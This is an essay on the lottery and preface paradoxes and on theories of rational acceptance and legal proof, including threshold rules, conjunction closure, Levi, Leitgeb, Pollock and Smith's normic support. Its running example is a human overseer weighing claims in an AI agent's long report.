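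The preface paradox usually requires a much longer list of claims than the lottery paradox, because independent errors sometimes fall in the same book and leave other books with none. The last column below gives the number of independent claims, each with a probability exactly at the threshold, at which an overseer following the rule must also accept that at least one of them is false.

| Threshold | Smallest inconsistent set that the rule can allow | Independent claims needed for a preface paradox |
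|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 59 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 6,905 |

The calculation also works in reverse, and Hawthorne and Bovens use such principles to model a person's degrees of confidence from their beliefs. Someone who is willing to believe that any given ticket will lose in a fair lottery of 100 tickets, but not in one of 99, has a threshold for belief above 98/99 and no higher than 99/100.

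If three claims in the agent's report cannot all be true, at least one of them has a probability of two thirds or less, however confident the agent seemed. The overseer should stop relying on all three until a check shows which is false. If it takes 150 claims to derive a contradiction, each of them can still be more than 99% likely, and the contradiction may give the overseer no reason to drop any particular claim. People who give up closure can therefore still criticise a set of claims by deriving a contradiction from it, but the criticism is weaker when the derivation needs more claims.

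### Whether arguments can do without closure

According to Douven, the first response to the lottery paradox was to reject conjunction closure, but most philosophers later decided that the drawbacks were too serious and looked for a replacement for the threshold rule. The main drawback is that rejecting closure makes ordinary argument hard to justify. Someone who infers a conclusion from several premises relies on all of them at once. If a person may accept each premise without accepting their conjunction, it is unclear why they should ever accept what follows from the premises together. This is especially awkward for an overseer, who accepts claims partly to use them as premises.

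The agent's main conclusion, however, shows why unrestricted closure is dangerous. Closure would let an overseer who accepted each of the argument's 40 steps accept them all together and send the termination letter. Given the stakes, the threshold for sending it is 0.95, but if errors are independent, the argument has only about a 67% chance of being sound. The overseer should not accept the conclusion without some other reason to believe it.

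Short arguments can still work without closure if their premises are more probable than the purpose requires. The probability that at least one of several claims is false is at most the sum of their individual probabilities of being false. Five claims at 0.99 therefore have a joint probability of at least 0.95, whether or not their errors are independent, and the overseer can use all five as premises for the letter. A sixth could bring the joint probability below the threshold. In 2012, Makinson proposed treating conjunction this way, as a "lossy" rule that people may use as long as they keep track of how much certainty they could lose each time. In Douven's collection, Gerhard Schurz also suggests probabilistic limits on conjunction in practical contexts.

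To follow such a rule, the overseer has to keep the probability of each claim after accepting it. This rules out a simpler method that Makinson calls "quick and dirty", which treats a claim as certain once it passes the threshold and combines it freely with others until something goes wrong. Makinson notes that the method has appealed to computer scientists working on inference in AI, and grants that people sometimes have no time for a better one. When they can estimate probabilities, the method wastes that information. An overseer who marks claims as "accepted" in a shared file and deletes the estimates is using this method, perhaps unintentionally.

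Wheeler (2005), in *On the structure of rational acceptance*, makes a more technical complaint about Hawthorne and Bovens. Wheeler argues that a satisfactory theory should both represent the acceptance of uncertain claims and provide a logic for drawing further acceptable conclusions from them, and that their framework does only the first. The sum of the doubts partly answers this complaint, since it shows when a particular conclusion is safe. But whether a conclusion is acceptable then depends on the premises' probabilities, not only on whether the premises are acceptable. Philosophers who want acceptance to work without these probabilities have instead looked for rules that keep closure, or have denied that high probability is what makes a claim acceptable.

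### Proving a case one element at a time

Courts have long faced the same problem. In most civil cases in the United States, the plaintiff must show that the claim is more likely true than not, which many legal scholars read as a probability above 0.5. The law divides the claim into elements, such as that the defendant was negligent and that the negligence caused the plaintiff's injury. According to *Death of Paradox*, jurors decide each element separately. Once they find one more probable than not, they treat it as established, put aside any remaining doubts and go on to the next, which is the quick and dirty method with a threshold of one half.

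L. Jonathan Cohen, whose later definition of acceptance includes closure, argued in 1977 that this practice does not fit ordinary probability theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives the example of a plaintiff who proves two independent claims, each to a probability of 0.7. Each claim meets the standard, but the probability that both are true is 0.49. With three independent claims at 0.6 each, the probability that all are true is 0.216. Cohen thought the courts' practice was sound, so he concluded that legal proof needs a different theory of probability.

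Schwartz and Sober (2017), in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings*, argue that the paradox arises only if proving every element to the standard is sufficient for the plaintiff to win. If it is only necessary, the plaintiff must also show that the whole claim is more likely than not, and the conflict disappears. They examined jury instructions and found that most jurisdictions treat proof of the elements as necessary but not sufficient, although forms that ask jurors for a separate verdict on each element make this less clear. By contrast, *Common Sense on Standards of Proof* holds that under American law a plaintiff who proves one element to 0.70 and another to 0.60 wins.

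If a plaintiff must prove the whole claim, and it has four independent elements of equal strength, each element must have a probability of more than 0.84. Schwartz and Sober defend this requirement, which may seem harsh, on the grounds that the whole story would otherwise not be more probable than not. They add that the elements of a real case are rarely independent, since the same evidence often bears on several of them. If negligence has a probability of 0.7, and causation has a probability of 0.8 given negligence, the two together have a probability of 0.56, and the plaintiff wins.

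Other replies to Cohen change what the court measures. Philip Dawid proposed in 1987 to measure how strongly the evidence supports a claim by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose each of the two independent claims had a probability of 0.5 before the trial and has 0.7 after it. This ratio is then about 2.3 for each claim and about 2.9 for their conjunction, so the evidence supports the conjunction more strongly than either part. Rafal Urbaniak later showed that the order can be reversed in other cases. Even strong support can leave a claim improbable, and the conjunction here still has a probability of 0.49.

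Edward Cheng suggested in 2012 that courts compare the plaintiff's account with each specific alternative. In the same example, the probability that both claims are true is 0.49, that only the first is true 0.21, that only the second is true 0.21, and that neither is true 0.09. The plaintiff's account is therefore more probable than each alternative. Urbaniak objects that the defendant needs only one of the alternatives to be true, and together they have a probability of 0.51. The objection also matters to an overseer when a letter will do damage if the agent's account is wrong in any respect, because the combined probability of error can be high even if each particular error is unlikely.

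Kevin Clermont would give a conjunction the value of its weakest part instead of multiplying the values of its parts, so elements at 0.6 and 0.7 yield 0.6. He takes this rule from fuzzy logic, which measures how well a description fits, as when someone calls a sloppily drawn figure 90% a circle. Schwartz and Sober doubt that the rule suits uncertainty about what happened. It would give the 200 claims in the agent's report, each at 0.99, a joint value of 0.99, which is the probability that all of them are true only if the claims must be either all true or all false.

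Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo recommend judging the whole story against all the evidence at once, without multiplying separate verdicts on its parts. They favour this as an alternative to probability thresholds, and Pardo's *The Paradoxes of Legal Proof* (2018) traces the paradoxes to the mistaken assumption that standards of proof are such thresholds. Brian Hedden and Mark Colyvan recommend a similar approach within probability theory. Their version suits an overseer better, because the threshold for a termination letter depends on the letter's consequences and applies however the overseer arrives at the probability.

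A company can easily recreate the courts' problem when it reviews a model's work. Suppose three lawyers each check a third of the steps behind the model's main conclusion, and each signs off once their part is 95% likely to be free of error. If the parts are independent, the whole argument is only about 86% likely to be free of error. For it to reach 95%, each lawyer would have to require about 98.3%.

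## Acceptance rules that never produce a contradiction

Some philosophers base acceptance on probability and still keep conjunction closure. Under most of their rules, the overseer lists the possibilities, rules some out, and accepts whatever is true in all those that remain. If two claims are each true in every remaining possibility, their conjunction is too, and the overseer accepts it. The accepted claims are consistent as long as at least one possibility remains, because they are all true in it. The rules differ in which possibilities the overseer rules out.

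### Levi's balance between error and information

The oldest of these rules dates from the 1960s. Levi (2005), in *Degrees of Belief*, presents it as a decision with two aims, avoiding error and gaining information. Someone who cared only about avoiding error would never accept anything uncertain, because the vaguest answer is always the safest. The rule has four steps:

1. Divide the possibilities into a partition, a list of answers to some question of which exactly one is true. Each answer is a cell.
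2. Give each cell a probability Q of being true and a share M of the content, which measures how much information the overseer would gain by ruling it out. The shares add up to 1, and they are equal if every cell is equally informative to rule out.
3. Choose an index of boldness q between 0 and 1.
4. Reject every cell for which Q is less than qM, and accept that the truth lies in one of the others.

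Levi derives the last step from expected value. An answer scores 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and either way loses q times the content shares of the cells it leaves open. Its expected score is the sum of Q − qM over those cells, so the best answer rejects exactly the cells where this difference is negative. The overseer can never reject every cell, because if Q were below qM in all of them, the probabilities would add up to less than q, but they must add up to 1.

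Suppose an agent finds three drafts of a termination clause, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 of being the signed version. If the content shares are equal and the boldness is 0.2, the cut-off is 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.067, and the overseer rejects only the third draft. Levi allows the overseer to apply the rule again to the remaining drafts. Their probabilities are now about 0.92 and 0.08, and the cut-off is 0.2 × 1/2, or 0.1. The overseer therefore rejects the second draft too and accepts that the parties signed the first.

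In a fair lottery with 100 tickets, the question of which ticket will win has 100 cells, one for each ticket. Each cell has a probability of 1/100 and, if all are equally informative, a content share of 1/100. The overseer would reject a cell only if 1/100 were less than q/100, which is impossible because q is at most 1. The overseer therefore suspends judgement on every ticket, however bold they are.

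The result changes if the overseer asks only whether ticket 1 will win. There are now two cells, each with a content share of one half, and "ticket 1 will win" has a probability of 0.01. An overseer with a boldness above 0.02 rejects it and accepts that the ticket will lose. The same is true of every other ticket when the overseer asks about it alone. *Levi and the Lottery* (Olsson, 2006) defends Levi's way of avoiding a contradiction, which is to forbid pooling answers to different questions. An overseer may accept an answer to one question, update the probabilities and go on to the next, but may not add all the answers at once.

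Olsson considers a lottery with a million tickets and an acceptance threshold of 0.99. Someone who rules out tickets one by one has to stop when 99 are left, because the next ticket's chance of losing is then 98/99, just under the threshold. This avoids a contradiction, but the person now accepts that the winner is among those 99 tickets, a claim that had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true at the outset. If exactly one of 100 configuration files caused an outage, and each is equally likely to be the culprit, an overseer using the same method with a threshold of 0.95 would clear 81 files without opening any. There is an 81% chance that the culprit is among the files cleared.

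When errors are independent, accepting one claim doesn't change the probability of the next. An overseer who considers an agent's 200 claims in sequence, each 99% likely to be true, therefore accepts them all. The overseer has then accepted that the whole report is free of error, which has a probability of 13%. Answering questions in sequence prevents inconsistency, but the overseer can still accept something improbable.

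Levi also means something stronger by acceptance than an overseer needs. On Levi's account, a person who accepts an answer becomes certain of it and stops treating its falsehood as a serious possibility. Olsson argues that acceptance is pointless otherwise. Hawthorne and Bovens use a notion of belief that only sorts claims by confidence, and Olsson objects that the believer then does nothing with the sorted claims. An overseer, however, can use this sorting to decide which claims to have checked.

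### Leitgeb's requirement of stability

In the 2010s, Hannes Leitgeb developed a different rule, which Mierzewski (2018) describes as a formal solution to the lottery paradox. Under this rule, the strongest proposition a person accepts must be stable, meaning that its probability stays above a chosen level, such as one half, given any information consistent with it. The person then accepts everything that follows from that proposition. When several propositions are stable, the examples below use the boldest one, which rules out the most.

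The overseer can test a set of remaining possibilities against the most damaging information still consistent with it, namely that the truth is either the set's least probable member or something outside the set. At a level of one half, a set that leaves out any real possibility is therefore stable exactly when its least probable member is more probable than everything outside the set combined. In a fair lottery, no set that leaves out a ticket can pass, because that ticket is as likely to win as any ticket in the set. The overseer again suspends judgement on every ticket.

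Suppose a report makes n independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, and each of the 2^n combinations of true and false claims counts as a possibility. The set containing only the all-true combination is stable if its probability, 0.99^n, is above one half. This holds for up to 68 claims, so the overseer accepts each claim and their conjunction. With 69 claims, 0.99^69 is just below one half and the set is no longer stable.

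The overseer then has to include some combinations with errors in the set of remaining possibilities. The 69 combinations with exactly one error are equally probable, so a stable set must include all of them or none. If the set includes them all, each claim is false in at least one remaining possibility, and the overseer can't accept any individual claim. Even this larger set is unstable, as are many larger ones, and the overseer can accept very little.

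| Independent claims, each at 0.99 | Probability that all are true | Strongest proposition the overseer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | All 10 are true |
| 68 | 0.505 | All 68 are true |
| 69 | 0.4998 | At least two of the 69 are true |
| 200 | 0.134 | At least one of the 200 is true |

Lengthening a report can therefore make its first claim unacceptable. Suppose an overseer has accepted 68 claims, including that the supply agreement has a ninety-day notice period, and the agent then adds a claim about an unrelated invoice. The evidence for the notice period claim and the claim's probability are unchanged, but the overseer must now stop accepting it and all the others.

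The rule behaves this way because it is a threshold rule whose threshold moves. Each possibility that the strongest accepted proposition leaves open is more probable than all the excluded possibilities combined, so a claim that is false in any open possibility must be less probable than that proposition. The threshold is therefore the probability of that proposition, and the overseer accepts exactly the claims that are at least that probable. With 68 claims the threshold is about 0.505, and with 69 it is almost 1.

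The higher the stability level, the fewer claims a report can contain if an overseer is to accept it whole. At a level of 0.95, which suits the termination letter, the limit is five claims. An overseer who adds up the doubts instead could also safely combine five premises that each have a probability of 0.99, but would never have to withdraw the individual claims.

According to Douven and Rott, Hans Rott criticised Leitgeb's proposal in 2017 as too sceptical. Rott calculated how often a randomly chosen probability distribution would yield an informative set of beliefs under different rules, and found that a similar theory by Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly did much better than Leitgeb's. Lin and Kelly reject a possibility when it is sufficiently less probable than the most probable one. Their rule is also riskier in a long report. Each possibility with exactly one false claim is 99 times less probable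 than the possibility with none, so an overseer who rejects anything at least 50 times less probable than the most probable possibility will accept all 200 claims together, even though the probability that they are all true is 13%.

### Pollock's defeaters

John Pollock handled the two paradoxes differently, by treating a claim's high probability as a defeasible reason to accept it, meaning one that other information can defeat. In *The Paradox of the Preface*, which shares its title with Makinson's paper, Pollock (1986) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think the claim false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt that the original reason supports the claim. For example, a theorem's appearance in a topology textbook by an eminent author is a good reason to accept it. A review reporting that a subtle mistake early in the chapter affects many of the later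 theorems would undercut that reason without showing that this theorem is false.

In a lottery with one guaranteed winner, the odds are an equally good reason to accept, for each ticket, that it will lose. But if all the other tickets lose, the remaining one must win, so the reasons for accepting that the others will lose combine into an argument that it will win. Pollock holds that an argument is as strong as its weakest step, so this argument is exactly as strong as the argument that the ticket will lose. The two arguments cancel out. The same is true for every ticket, so nobody should accept that any particular ticket will lose. Pollock calls this collective defeat.

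Collective defeat seems to rule out too much when applied to a book. The book's claims, together with the claim that at least one of them is false, also form an inconsistent set, and there is good reason to believe each member. If they all defeated one another, nobody could accept anything in a long book. Pollock thinks that conclusion is obviously wrong, and argues that the reason for expecting an error is weaker than it looks. That reason is the high proportion of similar books that contain errors. Given that all the claims but one are true, the probability of an error drops to the probability that the remaining claim is false, which is small. The book's claims therefore undercut the reason for expecting an error, whereas the expectation of an error only rebuts the claims.

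Pollock then argues that undercutting takes precedence, using the example of a room that sometimes fills with green poison gas. A warning light is green when the air is safe and white when there is gas, but through the gas a white light looks green. Someone looking through the window sees a green light, while a camera mounted right next to the light shows that it is white. They should trust the camera, because if the light is white, the room is full of green gas, which explains why the light looks green from outside. By the same reasoning, Pollock concludes that a reader may believe every claim in the book is true.

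For the agent's report, this is the conclusion that all 200 claims are correct, which has a 13% probability. The overseer has 200 separate claims, each 99% likely to be correct, and Pollock uses those claims to dismiss the evidence that some of them are false. Learning that 199 of them were correct would lower the chance of an error from 87% to 1%, but the overseer hasn't learned that. The principle that an argument is as strong as its weakest step doesn't account for how doubts add up, and neither does Clermont's rule for legal claims.

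### Why many formal repairs collapse

Pollock's later version of the rule (1995) is one of several that accept any highly probable claim unless it has a formally defined defeater. Three of these rules, by Pollock, Sharon Ryan and Douven, differ in detail, but under all of them a claim is defeated if it belongs to a certain kind of set of highly probable claims that can't all be true. Douven and Williamson (2006) show in *Generalizing the Lottery Paradox* that these three rules defeat nearly every claim.

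The argument works for any claim that is probable but uncertain, such as the claim that the notice period is ninety days. In a large enough fair lottery, each ticket's chance of losing exceeds the threshold. For each ticket, we can form the claim "either the notice period is not ninety days, or this ticket will lose", which is highly probable because its second half is. Together with the claim that the notice period is ninety days, these claims imply that every ticket will lose, which is impossible. The claim about the notice period therefore belongs to an inconsistent set of highly probable claims, so the rule forbids accepting it. The same is true of every other uncertain claim, so the rules allow people to accept only claims with a probability of 1.

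Pollock might avoid this problem because his rule applies only to "projectible" properties, meaning roughly those suitable for generalising from a sample, and he held that either-or combinations of such properties usually aren't projectible. Douven and Williamson reply that he never defined projectibility formally, so relying on it means giving up on a purely formal solution.

A more careful definition of the defeater might seem to solve the problem. Douven and Williamson therefore prove a general result, which rests on four assumptions:

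- There are finitely many possibilities, and all are equally probable.
- Some condition is sufficient for a claim to be acceptable.
- The condition is structural. It depends only on probability and logical form, so that if a claim meets it, so does any claim obtained by swapping possibilities in a way that preserves probabilities.
- Acceptability obeys conjunction closure.

They show that if any claim with a probability below 1 meets the condition, a contradiction is acceptable.

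To prove this, suppose a missing contract is equally likely to be in any of four boxes, and the claim "it is in box 1, 2 or 3" meets the condition. This claim rules out box 4. Swapping boxes 4 and 1 turns it into "it is in box 4, 2 or 3", which rules out box 1. The new claim has the same probability and logical form, so it meets the condition too. Two more swaps produce one acceptable claim that rules out box 2 and another that rules out box 3. By conjunction closure, the overseer may accept all four claims together, and so accept that the contract is in none of the boxes. With any finite number of possibilities, the same kind of swapping rules them all out.

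Weakening closure helps little. Even if the overseer may combine claims only when they are consistent, the swaps still lead to an acceptable claim that is true in just one possibility, so with a million possibilities its probability is one in a million. Douven and Williamson also show that the result still holds if the condition refers to how a claim became probable, as long as people update by the standard method of conditioning on what they learn.

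The assumption of equal probabilities has drawn the most attention. Douven and Williamson defend it by arguing that a good solution to the lottery paradox should at least work in the simplest cases, and they extend the result to infinite spaces in which most of the probability is evenly spread over finitely many possibilities. Smith, in *A Generalised Lottery Paradox for Infinite Probability Spaces*, shows that a very similar argument works under much weaker assumptions. A critical reply, *The Lottery Paradox Generalized?*, accepts the case against the three specific rules but denies that the general theorem extends that case or has the force Douven and Williamson claim for it. The reply holds that the theorem is better read as a precise description of the claims that a lottery with equal odds makes unacceptable.

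### How the question determines the answer

Levi's and Leitgeb's rules are compatible with this theorem, because an overseer who applies either rule to equally probable cells, with equal content shares in Levi's case, accepts nothing uncertain. The overseer can accept more only when something distinguishes the cells. In a report, the cells differ in probability. The combination with no errors is far more probable than any combination with three, so exchanging the two would change the probability of a claim. When the overseer asks only whether ticket 1 will win, the tickets remain equally probable, but the question singles out ticket 1. Exchanging it for ticket 2 would turn an answer to this question into an answer to a different one, so the condition for acceptance is no longer structural.

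The drawback is that what the overseer may accept depends on how they divide up the possibilities. The table shows the results of applying both rules to the 200 independent claims, each with probability 0.99. The results for Levi's rule use equal content shares and maximum boldness, and come from repeating the rule until no more cells can be rejected. The results for Leitgeb's rule use a stability level of one half.

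| Question about the report | Accepted under Levi's rule | Accepted under Leitgeb's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Is the first claim true? | It is true | It is true |
| How many claims are false? | Exactly two | At most four |
| Which claims are false? | None of them | Not all of them |

An overseer who follows Levi's rule as boldly as possible accepts that the report contains exactly two errors if they ask how many there are, but that it contains none if they ask which claims are wrong. The probabilities are the same in both cases. Being less bold only partly solves this problem. With q at 0.5, an overseer who asks which claims are wrong still accepts that there is at most one error, although the probability of that is about 40%.

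Leitgeb's rule is also sensitive to irrelevant detail. Suppose the overseer considers a claim with probability 0.99 together with the last two digits of an unrelated reference number, from 00 to 99. There are now 100 possibilities in which the claim is true, each with probability 0.0099. The claim fails the stability test because each of these is less probable than the claim being false, which has a total probability of 0.01. Levi's rule avoids this problem because dividing every cell evenly reduces its probability and its content share by the same factor.

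Defenders of these rules think it is normal in inquiry for what a person accepts to depend on the question being asked. Olsson argues that people always accept things in response to some issue, and that it is hard to see why anyone would care about acceptance otherwise. He also sees no advantage in pooling answers to different questions over taking the questions one at a time. Leitgeb similarly treats the partition as part of the context in which a person reasons, so that if changing it changes what they accept, this is no more mysterious than any other effect of context. *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) includes the question in its formal model, alongside the evidence and the prior probabilities, and argues that the resulting account compares favourably with Leitgeb's and with Lin and Kelly's.

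Leitgeb argues separately that someone who publishes a great many sentences in a long work asserts only that the vast majority are true, not that all of them are. The second row of the table is consistent with this. An overseer who asks how many of the 200 claims are false can accept that at most four are, which has a probability of about 95%. That helps the overseer judge the report as a whole, but it doesn't permit relying on the ninety-day notice period.

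These replies work best when an overseer has one decision to make. Whether the company may leave the supply agreement without penalty is a natural question with two answers, and the overseer has no reason to consider the invoices at the same time. These replies work less well for a report that several people will use for different purposes. If two reviewers each accept a claim as the answer to a different question, a manager who uses both claims in the same argument is pooling answers in the way that Levi forbids. To follow these rules, the reviewers would have to record the question with each accepted claim, and the manager would have to start again with a question that covers both claims.

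Douven and Williamson suggest looking beyond formal conditions to notions such as similarity or knowledge, which distinguish between equally probable possibilities. Normic support, one such notion, also keeps conjunction closure, but it ranks possibilities by how abnormal they would be, given the evidence.

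## Accepting a claim when its falsehood would be abnormal

When a wall looks red, that is good evidence that it is red. If it isn't, there must be some explanation for why it looks red, such as hidden red lighting or a hallucination. There is also good evidence that a given ticket in a fair million-ticket lottery will lose. But if it wins, that needs no special explanation, because some ticket had to win.

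The philosopher Martin Smith's *What Else Justification Could Be* (2010) bases an account of justified belief on this difference, and his book *Between Probability and Certainty* (2016) develops it. In Smith's account, evidence gives a claim "normic support" if, given that evidence, it would be abnormal for the claim to be false, meaning that its falsehood would need special explanation.

Whether an event is abnormal depends on whether it needs an outside cause, not on how often it happens. In one of Smith's examples, Tim would normally be home by six, but roadworks on the usual route delay him day after day. He may rarely arrive by six, but his late arrivals are still abnormal because each has an outside cause. A win for a particular lottery ticket is very rare, but it isn't abnormal because it needs no such cause.

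Normic support can therefore favour the less probable of two claims. Smith imagines setting up a computer to choose its background colour at random, with a 999,999 in a million chance of blue and a one in a million chance of red, and then leaving the room. Bruce, who knows none of this, walks in and sees a blue screen. Smith's evidence makes blue more probable than Bruce's does, since people presumably misperceive colours more than once in a million times. But Bruce can say that the screen is blue, while Smith should say only that it very probably is.

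### Merely statistical evidence and the Blue Bus

In 1941 a bus in Winthrop, Massachusetts, forced a driver named Betty Smith to swerve into a parked car. She sued Rapid Transit, the only company with a bus line on that street, but could not show that the bus belonged to the company. She lost the case and the appeal, although a civil claim is supposed to need only a probability above one half.

Philosophers discuss a simplified version called the Blue Bus case. *Merely Statistical Evidence and the Principle of Indifference* describes a route on which the Blue Bus company operates 80 buses and the Red Bus company operates 20. A bus hits a pedestrian, and the only witness can't tell which company it belonged to. There is an 80% probability that Blue Bus is liable, but most writers think a court should not find against the company on this evidence. *When probability is not enough* reports that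 most participants in a series of psychological studies shared this judgment about similar cases. Ross has since questioned the intuition, which had long served as decisive support for the orthodox view.

Courts do find companies liable on eyewitness testimony, which may be no more reliable than the market share. Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, raises the market share to 90% and doubts that testimony would make the company's liability that probable. The difference, on his account, is that false testimony would need an explanation, such as that the witness lied, hallucinated or saw another company's bus with a Blue Bus logo. If a court relied on the market share and was wrong, no such explanation would be needed, because the bus could simply have been one of the others. Smith proposes that courts should require normic support for a finding of liability, possibly in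 addition to a high probability.

In 2012, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed the rival explanation that courts want evidence that would have been different if the claim had been false. Smith objects that a court can't tell whether its evidence passes this test without already knowing a good deal about what happened. A lying witness's testimony fails this test, but a court with no reason to suspect the lie may reasonably rely on the testimony. Normic support depends only on the evidence in hand, so an overseer could assess it before knowing whether a claim is true.

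Attaching a number to evidence doesn't make it merely statistical. An American court held Hertz responsible for damage caused by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo, after hearing that Hertz owned 90% of such trucks. Smith argues that the logo gives normic support to the claim that the truck was Hertz's, and that learning the percentage doesn't remove this support.

DNA evidence is harder to classify. When police find a suspect only by searching a database for a match, Smith thinks the match probably lacks normic support, because an innocent person's profile can match by chance. Marcello Di Bello replies that if so, virtually no other evidence used at trial has normic support either. A witness, for example, can mistake a stranger for a suspect who happens to look the same. Unless Smith can say why that coincidence needs explaining and a chance DNA match does not, the account may exclude eyewitness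 testimony along with market-share evidence.

### Why a list is as well supported as its weakest claim

To make the idea precise, *The Hardest Paradox for Closure* (Smith 2020) ranks possible situations by how much explanation they would need, with the most normal needing the least. A body of evidence gives a claim normic support if the claim is true in all the most normal situations in which that evidence exists. The degree of support is the number of ranks through which the claim stays true, counting down from the most normal.

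Suppose an overseer has a signed supply agreement with a ninety-day notice period and an email saying that the company gave notice on 1 March. One possible ranking follows.

| Rank | How the overseer could have this evidence | The period is ninety days | Notice was on 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most normal) | Both documents are correct | True | True |
| 2 | The email's author confused two dates | True | False |
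| 3 | Someone altered the agreement after signing | False | True |

The claim about the date is true throughout rank 1 but not rank 2, so it has support of degree 1. The claim about the period is true throughout ranks 1 and 2, so it has support of degree 2. Their conjunction is true throughout rank 1 but false in the rank 2 cases where the date is wrong, so it has support of degree 1, the same as the less supported claim.

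The same reasoning applies to any number of claims. A conjunction is false if any of its claims is false, most normally the one whose falsehood would be least abnormal. Conjunction closure follows, because if every claim on a list is true in all the most normal situations, so is their conjunction.

Clermont's rule for legal claims also gives a conjunction the value of its weakest part. That would be a mistake if the values were probabilities, but Smith's degrees measure how abnormal it would be for a claim to be false. Explaining how one claim in a list of 200 could be false is enough to explain how the list could contain an error. An error is more probable in a longer list because more claims could be false, but it is no less abnormal.

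### Lotteries, dinner parties and long reports

In a fair lottery, each ticket's winning is as normal as any other's, so for each ticket, the most normal situations include one in which it wins. The odds therefore give no normic support to the claim that ticket 1 will lose. An overseer may accept that some ticket will win, but not that any particular ticket will lose, so the lottery paradox does not arise.

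Whether the overseer may accept the claims in a 200-claim report depends on the evidence for them. If a separate passage in the company's files gives normic support to each claim, the overseer may accept them all and, by closure, accept that the report contains no errors. Similar reports may always have contained errors, but Smith holds that this only makes an error likely, because every claim in this report could just happen to be true. If the overseer's only evidence is that 99% of the agent's claims are true, however, none of the 200 has normic support, and the overseer may accept none of them. A probability threshold of 0.99 would let the overseer accept each claim in both cases.

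Accepting that the first report has no errors means accepting something with a probability of only 13%, if errors are independent. For a report of 1,000 such claims, the probability would be about 1 in 23,000. Smith himself raises the problem with the example of a dinner party. All fifty guests have said they will come, and each is 90% likely to do so. If any guest fails to appear, there will be some explanation, such as a cold or a car accident, so the host has normic support for the claim that all fifty will come. The chance that they all will is about 1 in 200. As Silva observes, closure seems to make it rational to believe things that one is in a position to know are probably false.

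In 2010 Smith tentatively replied that the alternative is no better. It would be strange for the host to go through the guest list agreeing that each person will come and then refuse to agree that everyone will. A host worried about colds and car accidents would also hesitate over the individual guests, and say only that Chuck will probably come. In 2020 Smith added that it is unclear whether believing each of several claims differs psychologically from believing their conjunction.

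These replies are less convincing for acceptance than for belief, because whether to accept a claim depends on what the claim will be used for. The host can set a place for every guest and still refuse to pay a non-refundable fee that is worth paying only if all fifty come.

Smith also described a compromise that requires a claim to have both normic support and a high enough probability. He found it attractive but inelegant, since it gives up closure in exactly the cases that resemble the preface paradox. In the article on legal proof, he gives another reason to require a high enough probability. So many things can distort an eyewitness's memory that some distortion may be quite likely, even without signs of any particular one. The testimony then has normic support but a low probability. An overseer deciding whether to send a termination letter needs the compromise, because the expected harm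 from a mistake depends on how likely the mistake is, however abnormal it would be.

It is less clear that an overseer should always insist on normic support. A thousand claims with normic support, each 90% likely to be true, would contain about 100 errors, while a thousand claims with only statistical support, each 99.9% likely to be true, would contain about one. Smith answers that normic support protects in a different way, because any error must come from some interfering factor. This is useful to an overseer who can find the factor and remove it before the next report, but it helps little if the errors are harmful and nobody will investigate them.

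### Which model errors would need explaining

Smith's examples are about people and their evidence, so applying his account to model outputs extends it. Whether a particular claim has normic support depends on whether an error in it would have to come from some interference with the way the system normally works. The system's accuracy isn't enough to decide this, because evidence with a known error rate, even a high one, can still give normic support, as the Hertz logo and Tim's late arrivals show.

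Suppose first that the agent supports the ninety-day notice period with a quotation from the agreement. If ordinary software copied the passage from the file, any difference between the quotation and the agreement would need explaining, perhaps by a faulty scan or a corrupted file. If the model retyped the passage from the text it was given, it might have changed a word without any outside interference. The overseer can remove this doubt by having a program search the file for the exact quotation. An exact quotation supports only the claim that the document says ninety days. If the two companies often amend their agreements, it would be normal for a later amendment to have changed the period, so the overseer would need evidence that none did.

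Similarly, a computation may support only part of a claim. Suppose the agent writes a short program that adds ninety days to 1 March and prints 30 May. If the program uses a well-tested date library, an error in the addition would need an explanation, such as a bug or a hardware fault. But the agent decided what to add. If the agreement counts only business days, the program could run correctly and still give the wrong deadline. The overseer therefore has strong support for the claim that 30 May is ninety calendar days after 1 March, but no more support for the deadline than for the agent's reading of the clause.

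The case is different when the agent recalls a fact without a source, such as that the supplier's founder was born on 12 May 1957. Kalai and colleagues showed that models can be expected to get some rarely mentioned facts like this wrong. A wrong date would need no special explanation, because the model would be guessing, as its training encouraged. The overseer's evidence therefore resembles the Blue Bus company's market share. A model's statement that Paris is the capital of France has a better claim to normic support, because an error about such a commonly mentioned fact would be puzzling.

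A claim has normic support only if its falsehood would need more explanation than its truth. An error that merely has an explanation does not meet this requirement, since every model error can be explained by the computation that produced it, just as a lottery win can be explained by the path of the balls. If a model's answer about someone's birthday is a guess, the same account of how the model produces plausible dates explains the answer whether it is right or wrong.

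The overseer also has to know how the system arrived at the claim. If a report mixes quotations and recollections without marking which are which, a claim could be false simply because the system recalled it wrongly, which would not be abnormal. Appearing in the report therefore gives no claim normic support, even if most of the claims are careful quotations. A system that labels the source of each claim gives its overseer better evidence, provided the labels are trustworthy.

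### When the overseer learns that there is an error

In *Justification, Knowledge, and Normality*, Littlejohn and Dutant argue that Smith's account gives the wrong verdict in some versions of the preface paradox. In their main example, a patient at an eye exam identifies a long series of letters and numbers, all of which look clear. The doctor then says the patient made exactly one mistake. Littlejohn and Dutant think the patient may reasonably keep believing each answer while also believing the doctor. Smith's account doesn't allow this, because these beliefs contradict one another and so are never all true in the most normal situations.

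Smith also cannot say that the evidence of an error is merely statistical, as he does about an ordinary preface, because the doctor's being wrong would need explaining too. Some of the patient's answers must therefore lose their support. Littlejohn and Dutant object that if only some of them do, the account distinguishes between answers that look equally good to the patient, and that if they all do, it is too sceptical. They compare the case to that of a judge who learns from a reliable informant that exactly one of the many people the judge has convicted is innocent. If the judge could no longer reasonably believe that any particular one of them was guilty, and punishment requires such a belief, every prisoner would have to go free.

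Smith replies that learning that a set of claims contains an error removes support from only the weakest ones. He imagines telling an eminent primatologist three claims about primates, one from an encyclopedia, one from a newspaper and one overheard in conversation. The primatologist says that at least one is wrong but leaves before saying which. It would be reasonable to give up the overheard claim and keep the other two.

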